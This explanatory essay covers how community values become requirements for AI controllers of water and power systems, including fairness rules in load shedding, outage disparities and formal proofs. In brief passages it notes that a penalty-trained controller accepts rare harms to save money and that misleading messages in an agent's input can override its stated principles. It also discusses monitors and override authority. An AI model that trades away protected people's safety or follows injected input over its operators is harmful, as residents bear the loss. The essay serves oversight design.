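The limit on interruptions also allows more than it seems to, because a supply can comply while failing for seven days in a row or for 20 hours every day. The daily failures don't count because no single day passes entirely without water. Another South African government text requires service on at least 350 days a year, with no interruption longer than 48 hours. That permits about twice as many days without water but rules out the week-long failure. If a controller has to meet only the first rule, one long outage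 is as acceptable as several short ones. The revised national standards that the South African government (2025) took to public consultation require service on 358 days a year, which again allows seven days without water.

A written chain also helps locate disagreements. Van de Poel notes that people may disagree about whether a value is relevant, how much it matters, what it means, or how to specify it. Two residents who argue over 25 and 42 liters may disagree only about flushing, which a plumber can help them resolve. But if one of them thinks dignity means never having to queue at a shared tap, more evidence about liters won't settle the argument.

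Sometimes a different specification removes a conflict between values. Dutch engineers first planned to protect the land behind the Oosterschelde estuary with a closed dam. Fishermen and environmental groups objected that it would destroy the saltwater ecosystem. Safety didn't require keeping the sea out in calm weather, so the engineers designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather, as the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* recounts.

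### What IEEE 7000 leaves on file

IEEE 7000, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, turns this kind of reasoning into a procedure with records. IEEE approved it in June 2021, and the international standards bodies adopted it as part 7000 of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022).

*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes a method for turning values into testable requirements. A team first studies where and how the system will run. It then asks the people affected three questions, each from a different moral theory: what good or harm the system would do if many people used it, how it would affect their character over time, and which of their own principles it touches. The team groups the answers into core values, each with several "value qualities", the specific ways the value shows up in that setting. Executives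 and stakeholder representatives rank the core values. The team then turns each pair of value and quality into an "ethical value requirement", preferably with a testable threshold. Finally, it asks what could stop the system from meeting each requirement and adds a control against each threat.

A Value Register records values, qualities, requirements, threats and controls as a numbered chain. For a water company, dignity might be value 1, and not having to beg for water might be quality 1.1. Requirement 1.1.1 might be to supply 10 liters per person per day once an interruption passes 24 hours. One threat to meeting this requirement is that tankers cannot climb an icy hill, and the control is storage tanks at the top. If a manager later wants to sell the tanks, the register shows who they were for. Some requirements, such as hiring enough tanker drivers, need no software.

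The procedure does not supply the thresholds. The Standards Council of Canada's *ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022* (2022) notes that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy, so a team could follow every step and still have to set the limit of 1.2 itself. The ranking is also a problem for a public utility, because if a residents' panel has binding power over priorities, executives should not be able to reorder them afterwards.

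Spiekermann and Winkler warn against starting from a ready-made list of values. In one exercise, students assessed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion store. A group that had read such a list named privacy as the main issue. Another group went to the store and talked to customers, who mostly wanted help from staff and cared less about privacy if they got it. At a telemedicine company that had already fixed its business purpose, managers were reluctant to change it. A utility therefore has a reason to begin this work before it issues a tender. Most of this evidence comes from case studies by the group of Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the committee that wrote the standard.

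### Rules with exceptions

Some of what people ask for, such as a minimum volume, is a single number, but many requests are instructions with exceptions. Researchers at York, Toronto and elsewhere have developed a small language for writing these, called SLEEC after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it expresses. A rule has the form "when … then … unless …", often with a time limit. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) applies the language mainly to a robot that helps people at home.

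The same form would suit a utility whose AI runs home heat pumps. In the hypothetical rules below, capitalized names are events and lowercase names are facts the system can look up.

| Rule | Text | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | when HomeBelow16C then StartHeating within 30 minutes | A public health adviser |
| H2 | when GridEmergency then not StartHeating within 120 minutes | The grid operator |
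| H3 | when HeatingFault then PhoneResident within 10 minutes unless prefersText then TextResident | A disability group |

Each rule is reasonable by itself, but the two can conflict. Suppose a grid emergency begins at 6:00 p.m., so H2 forbids the system from starting the heating before 8:00. If a home drops below 16°C at 6:20, H1 requires heating by 6:50, and the controller has to break one of the rules. The same happens with any home that gets too cold in roughly the first 90 minutes of the emergency. After that, the controller can wait for the ban to end and still meet the deadline.

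To find such cases, software translates the rules into formal logic and searches the possible orders and timings of events for a point after which a rule will be broken whatever happens next. It then reports the sequence that led there. In this example, an emergency occurs, a home becomes cold 20 minutes later, and another 30 minutes pass. Calinescu and colleagues describe one method that compares rules in pairs and another that examines the whole set.

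This conflict is easy to spot among three rules, but real sets are much longer. For *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) asked eight specialists, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a doctor, to write rules for several systems. The software found 40 faults in the resulting 233 rules, or about one for every six. It checks for conflicts, redundant rules, sets that forbid something the system has to be able to do, and sets that still permit a harm someone has named. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version of these checks.

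The utility could make the repair in three ways. It could shorten the ban to less than 30 minutes, which helps the grid less, exempt cold homes and cut the same amount of power elsewhere, or keep the ban and drive people to a heated hall. All three can pass the check, so the software cannot choose among them, but they leave different people cold. The residents' panel or the utility's board should therefore decide, within what the grid operator has ordered, and an engineer fixing an error message should not decide alone.

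Two other projects suggest how to involve the right people. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) traces each conflict to the values and trade-offs behind the rules. In its example, a patient changes their consent while a device is tracking them outdoors, and the device can neither continue nor stop without breaking a rule. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), experts and stakeholders add exceptions to the basic rules and recheck them until no conflict remains. If the experts and stakeholders cannot agree, Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the system, which they consider a good outcome. However, a utility's older settings would then stay in force.

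A set of rules can also be free of conflicts and still be wrong. One rule required the home robot to call for help when it found someone on the floor, but only if the person agreed. An unconscious person cannot agree, so the robot could never have called for help for one. The check caught this only because someone had stated, as a separate requirement, that the robot must be able to help an unconscious person. The fix required a new ability to detect whether the person responds. H1 has a similar weakness, since it does nothing for a home without a working thermometer, and the software will not detect this gap unless someone specifies that such homes exist.

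### Language models as drafters and explainers

The reports from these checkers are hard to read, and several research groups have tried using language models to explain them or to write the rules. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) gave two small groups of experts in fields such as law and ethics 25 minutes to fix a set of rules containing deliberate faults. Both groups fixed all four faults, one of them in half the time, with the help of a language model that explained each conflict and suggested two repairs. Without the model, each group fixed two of the four faults in a second set before time ran out.

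Both groups worked with the model first and without it second. Practice should have helped them the second time, so the difference is probably real, although tiredness may explain part of it. Participants also reported that some suggestions had syntax errors. The study measured whether the conflicts disappeared, but not whether the experts would have chosen the repaired rules after thinking it over. A panel that accepts the model's first suggestion may leave a question of values to the model.

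Drafting formal rules from ordinary text is riskier, because a rule can be consistent and still differ from what people asked for. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) cites work in which models oversimplified or invented requirements. It adds that existing methods mostly check whether the output is well formed and give little help in judging whether it captures the original intent.

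One partial remedy is to have the model explain the formulas it writes. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), six models each translated 15 requirements five times, producing 450 formulas. The models also had to explain their formulas so that developers with no training in logic could spot wrong assumptions. A utility could show the same explanations to the residents who made the request. Repeating each translation also helps, because five different formulas for one sentence suggest that the sentence is ambiguous.

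### Acceptable-risk curves

Some requirements concern events so rare that nobody can test them by waiting for the events to happen. The societal risk curve described earlier, also called an F–N curve, is a tool for these cases that plots the frequency *F* of events that kill at least *N* people. A limit is a second line on the same chart, and the system fails the requirement if its curve rises above that line at any point.

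Suppose an engineer simulates a load-shedding controller over 10,000 years of weather and equipment failures. The simulation produces 200 events that kill at least one person. Ten of these kill at least 10 people, and one kills at least 100. The table compares these results with two possible limits.

| Deaths in one event | Simulated controller | Limit A | Limit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Once in 50 years | Once in 20 years | Once in 20 years |
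| 10 or more | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 200 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 2,000 years | Once in 200,000 years |

The controller meets limit A everywhere but fails limit B for the larger disasters. Limit A is *F* = 0.05/*N*, so an event ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare. Limit B is *F* = 0.05/*N*², so the same event has to be a hundred times as rare. The choice between them depends on whether a community thinks one disaster with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each. Dutch planners long used a steeper limit, like B, for hazardous sites. The bottom row is based on a single simulated event, which is weak evidence for any rate.

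ARIA wants to extend these curves to high-stakes AI to guide safety tests, fairness criteria and deployment decisions, but a panel asked to draw one might reasonably decline.

One reason is that a curve counts deaths without showing who dies. If everyone who died in the simulation used a ventilator, the curve would look the same. It can also miss deaths that are hard to attribute to a single event, such as those of older people who become ill days after losing their cooling. A panel may also suspect that the utility, which controls both the simulation and the budget for making the system safer, will treat the panel's signature as permission.

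A deeper objection is that lives and electricity bills have no common scale. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) cites philosophers who hold that some values cannot be compared this way, so it is misleading to assume every conflict fits into one calculation. Someone with this view may support spending more on backup power and still refuse to name an acceptable number of deaths.

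If the panel refuses to set a limit, whoever decides how many backup generators to buy will still set one in effect, but the panel will not have endorsed it. The utility should record the refusal and the panel's reasons, and name the regulator or official who set the limit instead. The panel can still demand things that do not require a curve, such as a separate limit on the risk to ventilator users, or a duty to make every improvement whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to the lives it would save.

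### What the numbers leave out

Mushkani's main argument applies to every requirement, not just those about deaths. AI systems need categories, so somebody has to decide what counts as a household, an interruption or a harm. He calls it "ontological flattening" when a meaning that people dispute, or that depends on their situation, becomes a fixed category or number that others treat as neutral. He uses the term only if the disagreement has also disappeared from the record and the people affected have no real way to contest the category.

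This problem can occur even when a meter measures accurately. The prepaid meters in Phiri shut off the water once a household had used its free monthly allowance of 6,000 liters, until someone bought credit. A household of twenty people using 15 liters a day each would run out on day 20. It would have received its full monthly volume but have no water for the last ten days of a 30-day month unless it could pay.

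Mushkani's evidence comes from his Montréal projects and interviews with 11 experts. In LIVS, residents' 634 initial concepts became six criteria. In Street Review, the model's inclusivity scores could drift toward measuring how attractive the streets looked, although participants had linked inclusivity to acceptance, safety and belonging. This evidence shows how flattening can happen but not how often, and Mushkani says nobody has yet validated his proposed audit method.

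An engineer could object that every specification leaves something out and that a controller cannot work with 634 concepts. Mushkani accepts this, and considers simplification legitimate if its scope is limited, the reasons, alternatives and dissent are recorded, and the people affected can seek a revision. A utility can do most of this by adding a few fields to its register, as in this hypothetical entry:

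| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Resident's own words | "I don't want to knock next door with a bucket." |
| Norm | No household has to ask its neighbors for drinking water |
| Requirement | At least 25 liters per person every day, and 10 liters delivered to the door each day once an interruption passes 24 hours |
| Alternatives considered | 42 liters, to include flushing; a shared tap on each street |
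| Left out | Visitors, pets, the embarrassment of waiting for a tanker |
| Participants' check | Six panel members rejected a first draft that set a monthly total |
| Dissent | Two members wanted 42 liters |

The participants' check works best with cases instead of formulas, because few residents can judge a formula but anyone can judge a month in which the draft requirement is met and the tap still runs dry on day 20. The engineer should look for such cases, and for cases that fail the requirement but seem harmless. If the whole panel objects to a result that passes, the requirement doesn't express the value they agreed on. If only some members object, the panel may never have agreed on what it wanted, and it has to discuss the norm again before anyone changes the number in the requirement.

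This takes time, and residents should not have to do it for every setting. It is most worthwhile for requirements that move losses from one group to another. For the rest, it takes almost no effort to keep the original wording and a short note of what the number omits. The engineers who later build the requirement into the controller will need both when they meet a case the panel never discussed.

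## Building the requirements into a controller and proving they hold

An engineer can build the same requirement into a controller in several ways, and the choice can change who loses power. "Share the cuts fairly" might become a weighted term in the objective, a constraint, a rank in a strict order of priorities, or a filter that checks each command before it reaches the equipment.

### One shortage under four rules

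Suppose a utility has to cut 20 megawatts (MW) for an hour. It serves group A, which needs 25 MW, and group B, which needs 75 MW. Its software prices lost power at £5,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for A and £10,000 for B. The table shows what the controller does if it only minimizes cost and if it must also obey one of three fairness rules.

| Rule | Cut from A | Cut from B | Share A loses | Share B loses | A's disparity ratio | Cost |
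|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least cost | 20 MW | 0 MW | 80% | 0% | Infinite | £100,000 |
| No group loses over half its supply | 12.5 MW | 7.5 MW | 50% | 10% | 5.0 | £137,500 |
| Disparity ratio of at most 1.2 | 5.7 MW | 14.3 MW | 22.9% | 19.0% | 1.2 | About £171,400 |
| Equal shares | 5 MW | 15 MW | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | £175,000 |

The cheapest plan makes the whole cut in A, because a megawatt-hour cut there costs half as much. Let *a* be the cut to A. The disparity cap requires *a*/25 to be at most 1.2 × (20 − *a*)/75, so *a* can be at most 5.7 MW. Cutting A by that much gives a plan whose cuts and cost are both close to those under equal shares.

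The rule about losing half is much cheaper, but A loses exactly half, the most the rule allows. A cost-minimizing controller will impose as much loss as a limit allows. A panel should therefore set each limit at a loss it would accept in every shortage, not only in a disaster.

### The judgment inside the price

Fairness adds to the cost in the table only because the two prices differ. If both prices were £7,500, every plan would cost £150,000. If the utility swapped the prices, the cheapest plan would take all 20 MW from B, and equal shares would cost £25,000 more than that plan, instead of £75,000 more.

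Economists call this price the value of lost load. They usually estimate it from what customers say they would pay to avoid a power cut, or from the output that businesses would lose. Both methods tend to produce higher figures for people and firms with more money. A low price for group A could mean that power cuts do its residents less harm, or only that the residents cannot afford to pay much to avoid them.

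Charging by the megawatt-hour also gives heavy users more influence. Suppose groups A and B each have 25,000 homes, and a home uses 1 kilowatt in A and 3 kilowatts in B. An hour without power then counts as £5 for a home in A and £30 for a home in B, so one home in B outweighs almost six in A, although the price per megawatt-hour is only twice as high.

A single price on lost power for all customers is simpler but not neutral, since it values each unit of energy the same whether it runs a ventilator or a pool pump. Greenough, Murakami and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty*, used $5,000 per MWh for all customers in a model of wildfire shutoffs, in which a utility turns off power lines so that they cannot start fires. They note that lost power is typically the largest part of the total cost, so this price strongly affects the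 plan.

Their model can also multiply the fire risk of each line by the social vulnerability of the neighborhoods it crosses. This gives vulnerable people more protection from fire, but it also makes the lines near them more likely to be shut off, while the model's penalty for cutting their power stays the same as everyone else's. Anyone who adds a weight for a vulnerable group should check which harm it multiplies.

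A utility can test how much its prices affect who loses power by rerunning the controller with equal prices. If different people lose power, the residents' panel should see where the original prices came from.

### When each kind of rule fails

No simple weight makes the controller prefer to split a cut equally between A and B. Suppose the utility tries to protect A by raising its price. The controller still takes all 20 MW from A if the price is below £10,000, and switches to taking all 20 MW from B once the price is above that.

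A curved penalty can split the cut between the two groups. For example, the designers could add a penalty proportional to the square of the gap between the groups' lost shares, and tune it until A loses 27.5 percent and B loses 17.5 percent, a gap of 10 points. If somebody later raises B's price to £15,000, the same penalty will allow a gap of 20 points. Weights can also do harm without anyone noticing. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) simulated a controller whose cost weights produced a disparity ratio of 5.61 for customers with medical or accessibility needs, which a capped fallback reduced to 0.69.

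A constraint applies whatever the prices are, but sometimes no plan can satisfy it. If the shortage grew to 60 MW, the rule against losing more than half would allow only 12.5 + 37.5 = 50 MW of cuts. The software would then need a fallback rule, such as cutting both groups by the same percentage, which would be 60 percent.

Stricter fairness constraints fail more often. In *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*, Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024) simulated 9,765 patterns of damage to a small network with 11 customers. Their constraint uses the customers' total loss divided by the square root of the sum of their squared losses. This ratio is 1 if one customer bears the whole loss and √11, about 3.3, if all 11 lose the same amount. A setting, ε, between 0 and 1, determines how equal the losses must be.

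A plan always existed when ε was 0.5 or less. At 0.9, no plan existed in 1,715 cases, and exact equality was impossible in 9,131. This is probably partly because the rule equalizes megawatts, so a small customer has to lose as much power as a large one. A rule that equalized the share of demand each customer loses might be feasible more often.

Sundar and colleagues also tried putting fairness in the objective, with a setting that penalizes large losses more heavily the higher it is set. In about 73 percent of the cases, raising this setting did not steadily make the losses more equal. The comparison gives the constraint an advantage, because the researchers measured equality with an index that their constraint controls directly. A setting that guarantees a known minimum of equality is still useful to a panel.

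Under a strict order of priorities, a lower aim counts only when plans tie on every aim above it. The kidney exchange algorithm described earlier, for example, maximized the number of transplants and used people's scores only to choose among plans that tied. *Fairly Wired* (2025) applies one such order, leximin, to electricity. Leximin makes the worst-off household as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. The paper works with households because methods that share power cuts among points on the grid are often unfair to the households served by each point.

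Strict priority orders fail by accepting large costs for tiny gains. If the worst-off group comes first and cost second, the controller in the example chooses equal shares without considering cost, because no other plan does as well for the worst-off group. If the order instead treated all plans in which no group loses more than 22 percent as tied, the controller would choose the cheapest of them, and the bill would fall by £2,500. *Fairness as an Investment* (2026) reports a similar benefit for virtual power plants, which pool many customers' devices and run them together. Allowing some slack in the fairness rule gave substantially higher profits than the strict version and left inequality almost unchanged.

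A priority order also doesn't protect an aim that nobody listed. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) simulated the repair of a 33-node network over the 24 hours after a disaster. One version of the software put vulnerable areas first and cost second, and it left the worst-served location with about 36 percent less service than the network could have given it. Another plan served the vulnerable areas equally well, gave that location the best service possible, and cost about 0.1 percent more.

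A filter sits between the controller and the equipment and blocks forbidden commands. It works with any controller, even one whose reasoning nobody can inspect, but it needs a permitted action to replace each one it blocks. Suppose the controller orders the full 20 MW cut from A, and the filter limits it to 12.5 MW. The grid is still 7.5 MW short, and if nothing else makes up the difference, the frequency will fall until automatic protection disconnects customers regardless of the utility's list.

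A filter that checks one command at a time can also miss a pattern of repeated cuts. It would let A lose half its supply in every shortage of the year. To prevent this, the filter needs a record of past cuts and a limit on their total.

These tools work best together. After constraints and weights have produced a plan, an independent filter can recheck the most important limits before any command takes effect.

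### What fairness cost in simulations

Researchers have measured the cost of fair rules on test networks, and the results range from almost nothing to ruinous.

In the simulation by Mao and colleagues, the cheapest repair plan left one area without power for 17 hours. A rule that put the worst-served location first reduced this to 10 hours, but raised the cost by 52 percent and reduced the total power delivered by about 6 percent. When the researchers allowed fairness to add at most 25 percent to the cost, the software found a plan that added only 8.6 percent. That plan raised service at the worst-served location from 50 percent of the best possible level to about 71 percent, which is more than two-fifths of the improvement under the worst-first rule for about a sixth of the extra cost.

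Putting more emphasis on fairness did not always raise costs further. The researchers used a family of objectives with a single setting, α. Setting α to 0 ranks plans by the total of everyone's service, setting it to 1 ranks them by the product of the shares, and larger values approach the worst-off test. Costs rose by 54 percent at α = 1 and 88 percent at α = 2, but by only 52 percent under the worst-off test. The likely reason is that the fairness rules count each location's share of demand equally, regardless of the location's size. When the researchers gave every location the same demand, stronger fairness settings no longer reduced the loss of delivered power. A utility therefore has to run a setting on its own network to find out what it will cost.

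Much of the cost came from changing the order of repairs. An area with no working line to a power source stays dark whatever the controller's settings are. Once the lines work, software can often shift scarce power toward vulnerable areas without changing the repair schedule. (Mao and colleagues assigned the vulnerability scores at random, so the simulation does not describe any real community.)

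Shutting off power to prevent wildfires raises the same problem repeatedly through a season. *Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages through Optimized Power Shut-Offs* (Rhodes, Ntaimo and Roald, 2020) reports that California's shutoffs cut off almost a million customer accounts at their peak in October 2019. Utilities have typically turned off every line above a fixed level of risk. An optimizer can instead choose among combinations of lines to turn off that reduce total fire risk by about the same amount but leave different communities without power.

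Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, used that freedom to spread the burden. They simulated ten days of high fire risk in June 2021 on a 73-node test network, using real demand data and risk forecasts. Without a fairness rule, customers lost 13.7 percent of their power. The researchers then penalized further cuts more heavily in places that had already lost a lot of power, giving older losses less weight. This made the cuts more even and raised the total loss only to 14.7 percent. The shutoffs removed 92.5 percent of the fire risk, down from 92.8 percent without the rule.

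The total loss rose to 43.7 percent under a different rule, which required the software to narrow the gap between the places that lost the most and the least. The researchers think the software narrowed the gap by cutting power to places that could have kept it. The same thing can happen in the two-group example if a broken line limits A to 15 of its 25 MW. Equal shares would then require cutting 30 MW from B, although none of that power could reach A. A fairness rule should therefore never require cutting one group's supply unless the cut helps somebody else or protects the grid. The better rule raised the total loss only modestly, but the increase may be larger on real grids, because the test network has unusually many generators and spare lines.

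Traffic engineers face a similar choice between reducing total delay and reducing the longest wait. In the Melbourne simulations, pedestrians' waits could differ greatly even when total delays were similar. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) adds a penalty for uneven queues to software that tells robot vehicles when to enter an intersection. The penalty sharply reduced the longest waits. *FairSCOSCA* (2026) argues that recent research has concentrated on learning systems and neglected the control systems cities already use, and it proposes fairness changes to two of these, SCOOT and SCATS. This may be more practical for a city with one of those systems, because it can keep its equipment and change the rules that time the lights.

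### Who lost power in real outages

In February 2021, record cold disabled much of the Texas power supply, and utilities cut off customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million customers lost power. Because these cuts were largely deliberate, they provide some of the best evidence on the effects of existing load-shedding rules.

*The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah et al., 2023) compared satellite images of nighttime lights before and during the storm. About 33 percent of people in the areas with the largest minority populations lost power, compared with 18 to 19 percent in predominantly white areas. Areas with hospitals, police stations or other critical facilities were about 16 percent less likely to lose power, but this difference did not explain the gap between minority and white areas. After the researchers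 adjusted for other factors, higher income was also associated with a higher chance of losing power, mainly in areas with large minority populations.

Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022), in *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, used cell phone activity to estimate outages in the Houston area. They too found worse outages in tracts with more Black or Hispanic residents but, unlike the other study, also found worse outages in poorer tracts. The two studies cover different areas and use different, imperfect signals. Clouds can hide lights from a satellite, and phone activity also drops when people leave home.

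Neither study shows why the differences arose. The gap that Shah et al. found shrank when they compared areas within the same county, so part of it reflects which counties lost power. A utility that spares circuits with hospitals has to cut more power from its other circuits, and who lives on those depends on where people settled and how engineers laid out the network. A rule that never mentions race can therefore produce a racial gap that nobody intended, and the utility will not know unless it measures the outcome.

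The researchers used satellites and phones because they could not get detailed utility records. The Houston team asked the electricity company for data but did not get it. A specification can easily fix this by requiring the controller to log each circuit it cuts and the utility to publish the totals by neighborhood.

Storm damage causes unequal outages before any controller acts. In *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally*, Lim, Román-Palacios and colleagues (2026) analyzed satellite images from 30 hurricanes and ranked neighborhoods by a measure of minority status and limited English. A neighborhood's chance of an outage rose by 3.5 percentage points for every ten percentile points it ranked higher. Adjusting for trees and paved ground reduced that increase to 0.7 points, which was still statistically significant. *Unequal power outages induced by natural disasters* reports that,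 nationwide, disasters lengthened outages by about 9 percent in poor counties and 5 percent in others. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites an analysis in which highly vulnerable counties had about three times as many outages of eight hours or more as the least vulnerable.

A fair controller can correct only part of this. If one district's lines fail more often, the utility has to trim trees, bury cables or install batteries there. The disparity ratio should count power lost for any reason, because a controller that shares deliberate cuts equally will still leave that district worse off over the year.

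### Learned controllers and language-model agents

The rules so far suit a conventional optimizer, which searches a list of permitted plans. Reinforcement learning instead trains a controller's neural network in a simulator to maximize a score. The network then turns measurements directly into actions, without checking them against a list of constraints unless engineers add one.

Reinforcement learning is attractive when a problem is too hard or too slow to solve with an optimizer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026), sending more power through a line makes it more likely to start a fire, so the controller has to account for how each decision changes the risk it faces at the next one.

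Engineers often train a neural-network controller to follow a rule by subtracting points when it breaks the rule, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a violation. Suppose the penalty for cutting off a ventilator user is £1 million. An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so has an expected penalty of £100, so the controller will take it to save £101. Raising the penalty reduces this risk, but it doesn't help with rare emergencies that may never come up in training, where the network's response is hard to predict.

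Machine learning can also assist an optimizer without replacing it. *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (2024) limits how disproportionate the power cut at any location can be, and uses learning to identify which constraints will restrict the plan, so the optimizer can solve a smaller problem quickly enough for real-time use. If the learned model misses a constraint, the plan could violate it, so the software should check the finished plan against every constraint.

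A utility that uses a language-model agent can also state a value in ordinary words, such as "never cut off people who depend on medical equipment". The model processes this instruction as part of its input, along with alarms, emails and the operator's requests. Like the rest of the input, the instruction affects how likely each output is, but it does not make any output impossible, and a misleading message elsewhere in the input can outweigh it.

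Even very good compliance may not be enough. An agent that issues a command every 15 minutes issues 96 a day. If it follows the principle with 99.9 percent of its commands, it will violate the principle about once every ten days. A constraint in an optimizer excludes the forbidden plan every time, if the data are right and the software has no bugs.

A constraint protects only the addresses in its register. The one advantage of written principles is that they can apply to cases nobody listed. For example, an agent drafting tomorrow's plan might find a note about a new dialysis clinic in the customer records and suggest protecting the clinic. The safest arrangement is to let the agent suggest plans and additions to the register, but to send every command through a numerical filter that does not take the agent's explanations as input.

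### Proving that a controller meets its specification

Nobody can simulate every possible day, so simulations can show that a controller broke a rule but not that it never will. A mathematical proof can cover every possible day. ARIA, the British research agency whose work on combining preferences was described earlier, funds tools for such proofs through its Safeguarded AI program.

The approach has three parts. A mathematical model describes how the system behaves, including equipment failures and other uncertain events. A specification defines acceptable behavior, for example by limiting the probability of a harmful outcome. A certificate is evidence that the controller meets the specification in that model, in a form that a small, trusted program can check. Finding a certificate may take an enormous search, which AI can carry out, but checking one is much easier. People who rely on the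 certificate therefore don't need to trust the AI that found it.

For example, a clinic's backup battery might be required to hold at least 2 MWh at all times. A neural network sets how much energy to draw each hour, and a filter limits the draw to a tenth of whatever the battery holds above 2 MWh. If the battery starts an hour with 2 + *h* MWh, where *h* is zero or more, it ends the hour with at least 2 + 0.9*h*, which is still at least 2. The same argument applies to every following hour, so the battery never falls below its minimum, whatever the network outputs. The certificate is the quantity *h* together with the argument that it never becomes negative, and checking it doesn't require understanding the neural network.

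Proofs are much harder for real grids. In its May 2026 program thesis, ARIA accepts that engineers may not find an exact proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. It hopes to train other networks to find certificates for such systems. It also describes a design in which a monitor watches the main controller, a backup controller can take over, and the proof covers all three together.

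The best precedent is HACMS, a US defense research program that used proofs to build secure software for vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The proved components withstood sustained attacks by testers. But the effort needed to write proofs has historically grown quickly with the size of the system, and ARIA is betting that AI will change this.

AI progress has also changed the program. ARIA had planned to fund a team to build specialized AI that would use its tools, but it dropped the funding round shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 28, 2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency also widened the tools' purpose beyond the control of physical systems to software, hardware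 and groups of AI agents.

The May 2026 thesis, by the new director, Nora Ammann, confirms that £18 million moved from specialized AI to the tools and says that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind proof-checking "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The program now starts with cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading example was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems use. Such a firewall could keep attackers away from a controller, but it would not affect whom the controller serves first. Energy and water operations are still listed as possible applications, though the program is due to end in late 2027.

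SAGEflex, a project at the University of Oxford, aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on Great Britain's grid. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that one central computer could not direct so many devices, so the team uses reinforcement learning to train many small controllers to work together. Grid operators will not adopt the method without safety guarantees, which it currently lacks. The team therefore plans a set of test problems, a platform for training and comparing controllers, and a connection to ARIA's proof-based workflow. The main results the project lists so far are a training method for large groups of devices and a way for AI data centers to help steady the grid's frequency, and it does not yet list a controller with a proof.

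If SAGEflex succeeds, its proofs will probably cover physical limits such as voltage and line capacity. Meeting those limits does not ensure fairness between homes. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026) explains that maximizing efficiency on a local network disadvantages certain customers because of where they are connected. A coordinator could keep every voltage within its limits and still turn down the heat pumps in the same homes at the far end of a street every evening.

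### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that a controller meets its specification in the model, but not that the model matches the real system or that the specification is what people want.

The battery proof assumes that energy leaves the battery only when the controller draws it. Real batteries slowly lose charge, so this one could fall below 2 MWh even if every step of the proof is correct. A faulty sensor could have the same effect. Engineers can reduce such errors by comparing the model with measurements while the system runs, as ARIA proposes. A regulator also needs a way to confirm that the proof applies to the installed software, not an earlier version.

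No measurement can reveal the other kind of error. If the clinic needs 3 MWh to get through a night, the controller will meet its specification and the clinic will still lose power before morning. In the 20 MW example, an engineer could prove that the controller always finds the cheapest plan, but that proof would also guarantee that group A loses 80 percent of its supply every time the same shortage occurs. Proving that the disparity ratio stays below 1.2 would be more useful, but it would not show whether a ventilator user in either group keeps power.

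ARIA acknowledges that as proofs improve, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to examine closely. It also asks how to ensure that those affected by choices about acceptable risk see them as legitimate. It aims for specifications close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection. No proof checker can test for that, so panels, surveys and elected boards become more important as the mathematics improves. There is also a risk that a utility will present a proof to residents as if it settled whether the rule is fair.

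The same tools can help residents find a bad specification. An engineer can use them to find the worst outcome a rule permits, as well as to check whether the controller obeys it. Under the rule that no group loses more than half its supply, group A could lose half in every shortage, all year, while group B loses far less. If the residents' panel finds that unacceptable, it should change the specification before anyone spends money on proving that the controller meets it.

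## Overriding the system and revising its rules

A controller can meet its specification and still harm people in a case nobody considered. If residents discover this during a shortage, there is no time to rewrite the rules, so someone needs the authority to switch to a safer way of running the system. Afterwards, someone has to decide whether the rules should change.

Rashid Mushkani, the researcher behind the Montréal street projects, proposes a procedure for such emergencies in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*. The Right-to-Override sets out who may pause a controller, on what evidence and for how long. The paper's Deliberative Audit Method is a series of reviews in which engineers and community organizations test these arrangements before launch and, after an incident, study what went wrong.

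### Who may pause a controller

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system, and North American grid standards define emergency operations. Mushkani argues that such rules do not fully specify who outside the operating organization may step in, and he proposes three levels of authority.

| Level | Who acts | Grounds | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator stop | Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
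| 2: Municipal pause | A designated city official | Equity, accessibility or service quality has crossed an agreed threshold | 72 hours |
| 3: Civic board hold | A standing board that includes community representatives | The harm is material, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

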